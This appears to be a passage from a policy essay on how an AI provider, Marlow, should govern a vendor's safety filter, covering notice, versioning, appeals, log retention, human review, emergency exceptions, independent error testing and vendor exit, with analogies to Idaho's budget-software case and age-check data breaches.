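#### Rules, versions and notice

Marlow should publish the categories that Gatewell's filter covers and what happens when the filter flags something. Marlow can keep the exact threshold and the test examples confidential, because publishing them would help attackers, but its regulator should see both.

Each change to the filter or threshold needs a version number, a date and a test on a stored sample showing who would gain or lose access. Unexplained changes can create legal problems, as they did in Idaho. In July 2011, the state changed the weights, variables and starting amount in its budget software, and many people's budgets fell. According to Midpage, the notices gave only the new amount. A federal appeals court found one of the state's notices inadequate because it did not explain why budgets had decreased.

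A blocked user should learn which category the filter applied, whether a person looked at the case, and how to appeal. The appeal should always go to Marlow, even if its vendor, Gatewell, has to supply the evidence. The user would then have one company to deal with, and Marlow would find out how often Gatewell was wrong.

#### Logs that do not create a new danger

An appeal needs a record of the question, the score, the version and the action taken, just as the air traffic controllers needed their samples, but stored records can leak. Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) warned in February that compulsory age checks create large central stores of biometric data. In September, Techdirt's *age assurance* page reported a breach at an identity-check company that exposed 153 million scans of driving licences.

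One breach is a good reason to delete age-check scans as soon as the check is complete and keep only the result, but it cannot prove Techdirt's conclusion that no age check is safe. Gatewell could encrypt blocked questions and delete them after 90 days unless the user appealed.

#### Human review and emergencies

A reviewer must be able to change the result. In Idaho, the officers who heard appeals could send a case back but could not raise a budget. Marlow's reviewers should be able to restore an account immediately. They should also be able to record that a user is a verified vaccine researcher, so that a person reviews her next flagged question before the filter can suspend her again.

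Some cases cannot wait for an appeal. If the filter blocked a public health laboratory's questions during a disease outbreak, a duty officer at Marlow should be able to relax it for that laboratory within an hour. A second person should have to approve the exception, which should lapse after 72 hours unless Marlow renews it. Marlow may also need to tighten the filter quickly after discovering a new danger. That change should also expire unless tests support keeping it.

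#### Independent tests of both kinds of error

Someone other than Gatewell should measure the error rates, because a vendor has an interest in good figures. False alarms are easy to measure by reading a random sample of flags. In a sample of 1,000, a tester would expect to find about two dangerous sessions.

Misses are much harder to measure, because only five of the nearly 10 million sessions the filter let through were dangerous. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including one. The tester therefore has to plant realistic test sessions. If the filter caught 285 of 300, its detection rate for sessions of that type would probably be between 92 and 97 percent. Marlow should repeat the test after every major update and report false alarms separately by language and profession, because the average can be low even when the rate among biologists is high.

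### Leaving a vendor

A developer or agency may stay with a poor vendor because leaving is difficult. Gatewell's scores can't be used in another company's system, so Marlow would have to set and test a new threshold. If Gatewell also holds the logs, Marlow cannot easily compare the two filters on past cases or answer open appeals.

Public bodies can find it even harder to stop using a vendor's system. Houston's school district stopped using SAS's scores in 2016, when its contract ended, but Idaho had to replace a system that thousands of people depended on for care. The state agreed in a 2016 settlement to develop a new one. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

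Marlow should plan its exit before signing the contract, while Gatewell still wants the sale. Marlow should own the logs, receive them in a format other companies can read, and have the right to keep the service for six months after giving notice. It could then run a replacement alongside Gatewell's filter for a month, without letting the new one block anyone, and have reviewers examine the sessions on which the two disagreed. Two filters with the same false-alarm rate may block quite different people, so Marlow should know whom the new one would block before it switches. After the last appeal ends, Gatewell should delete its copies of users' questions and identity records and let an outsider confirm the deletion.
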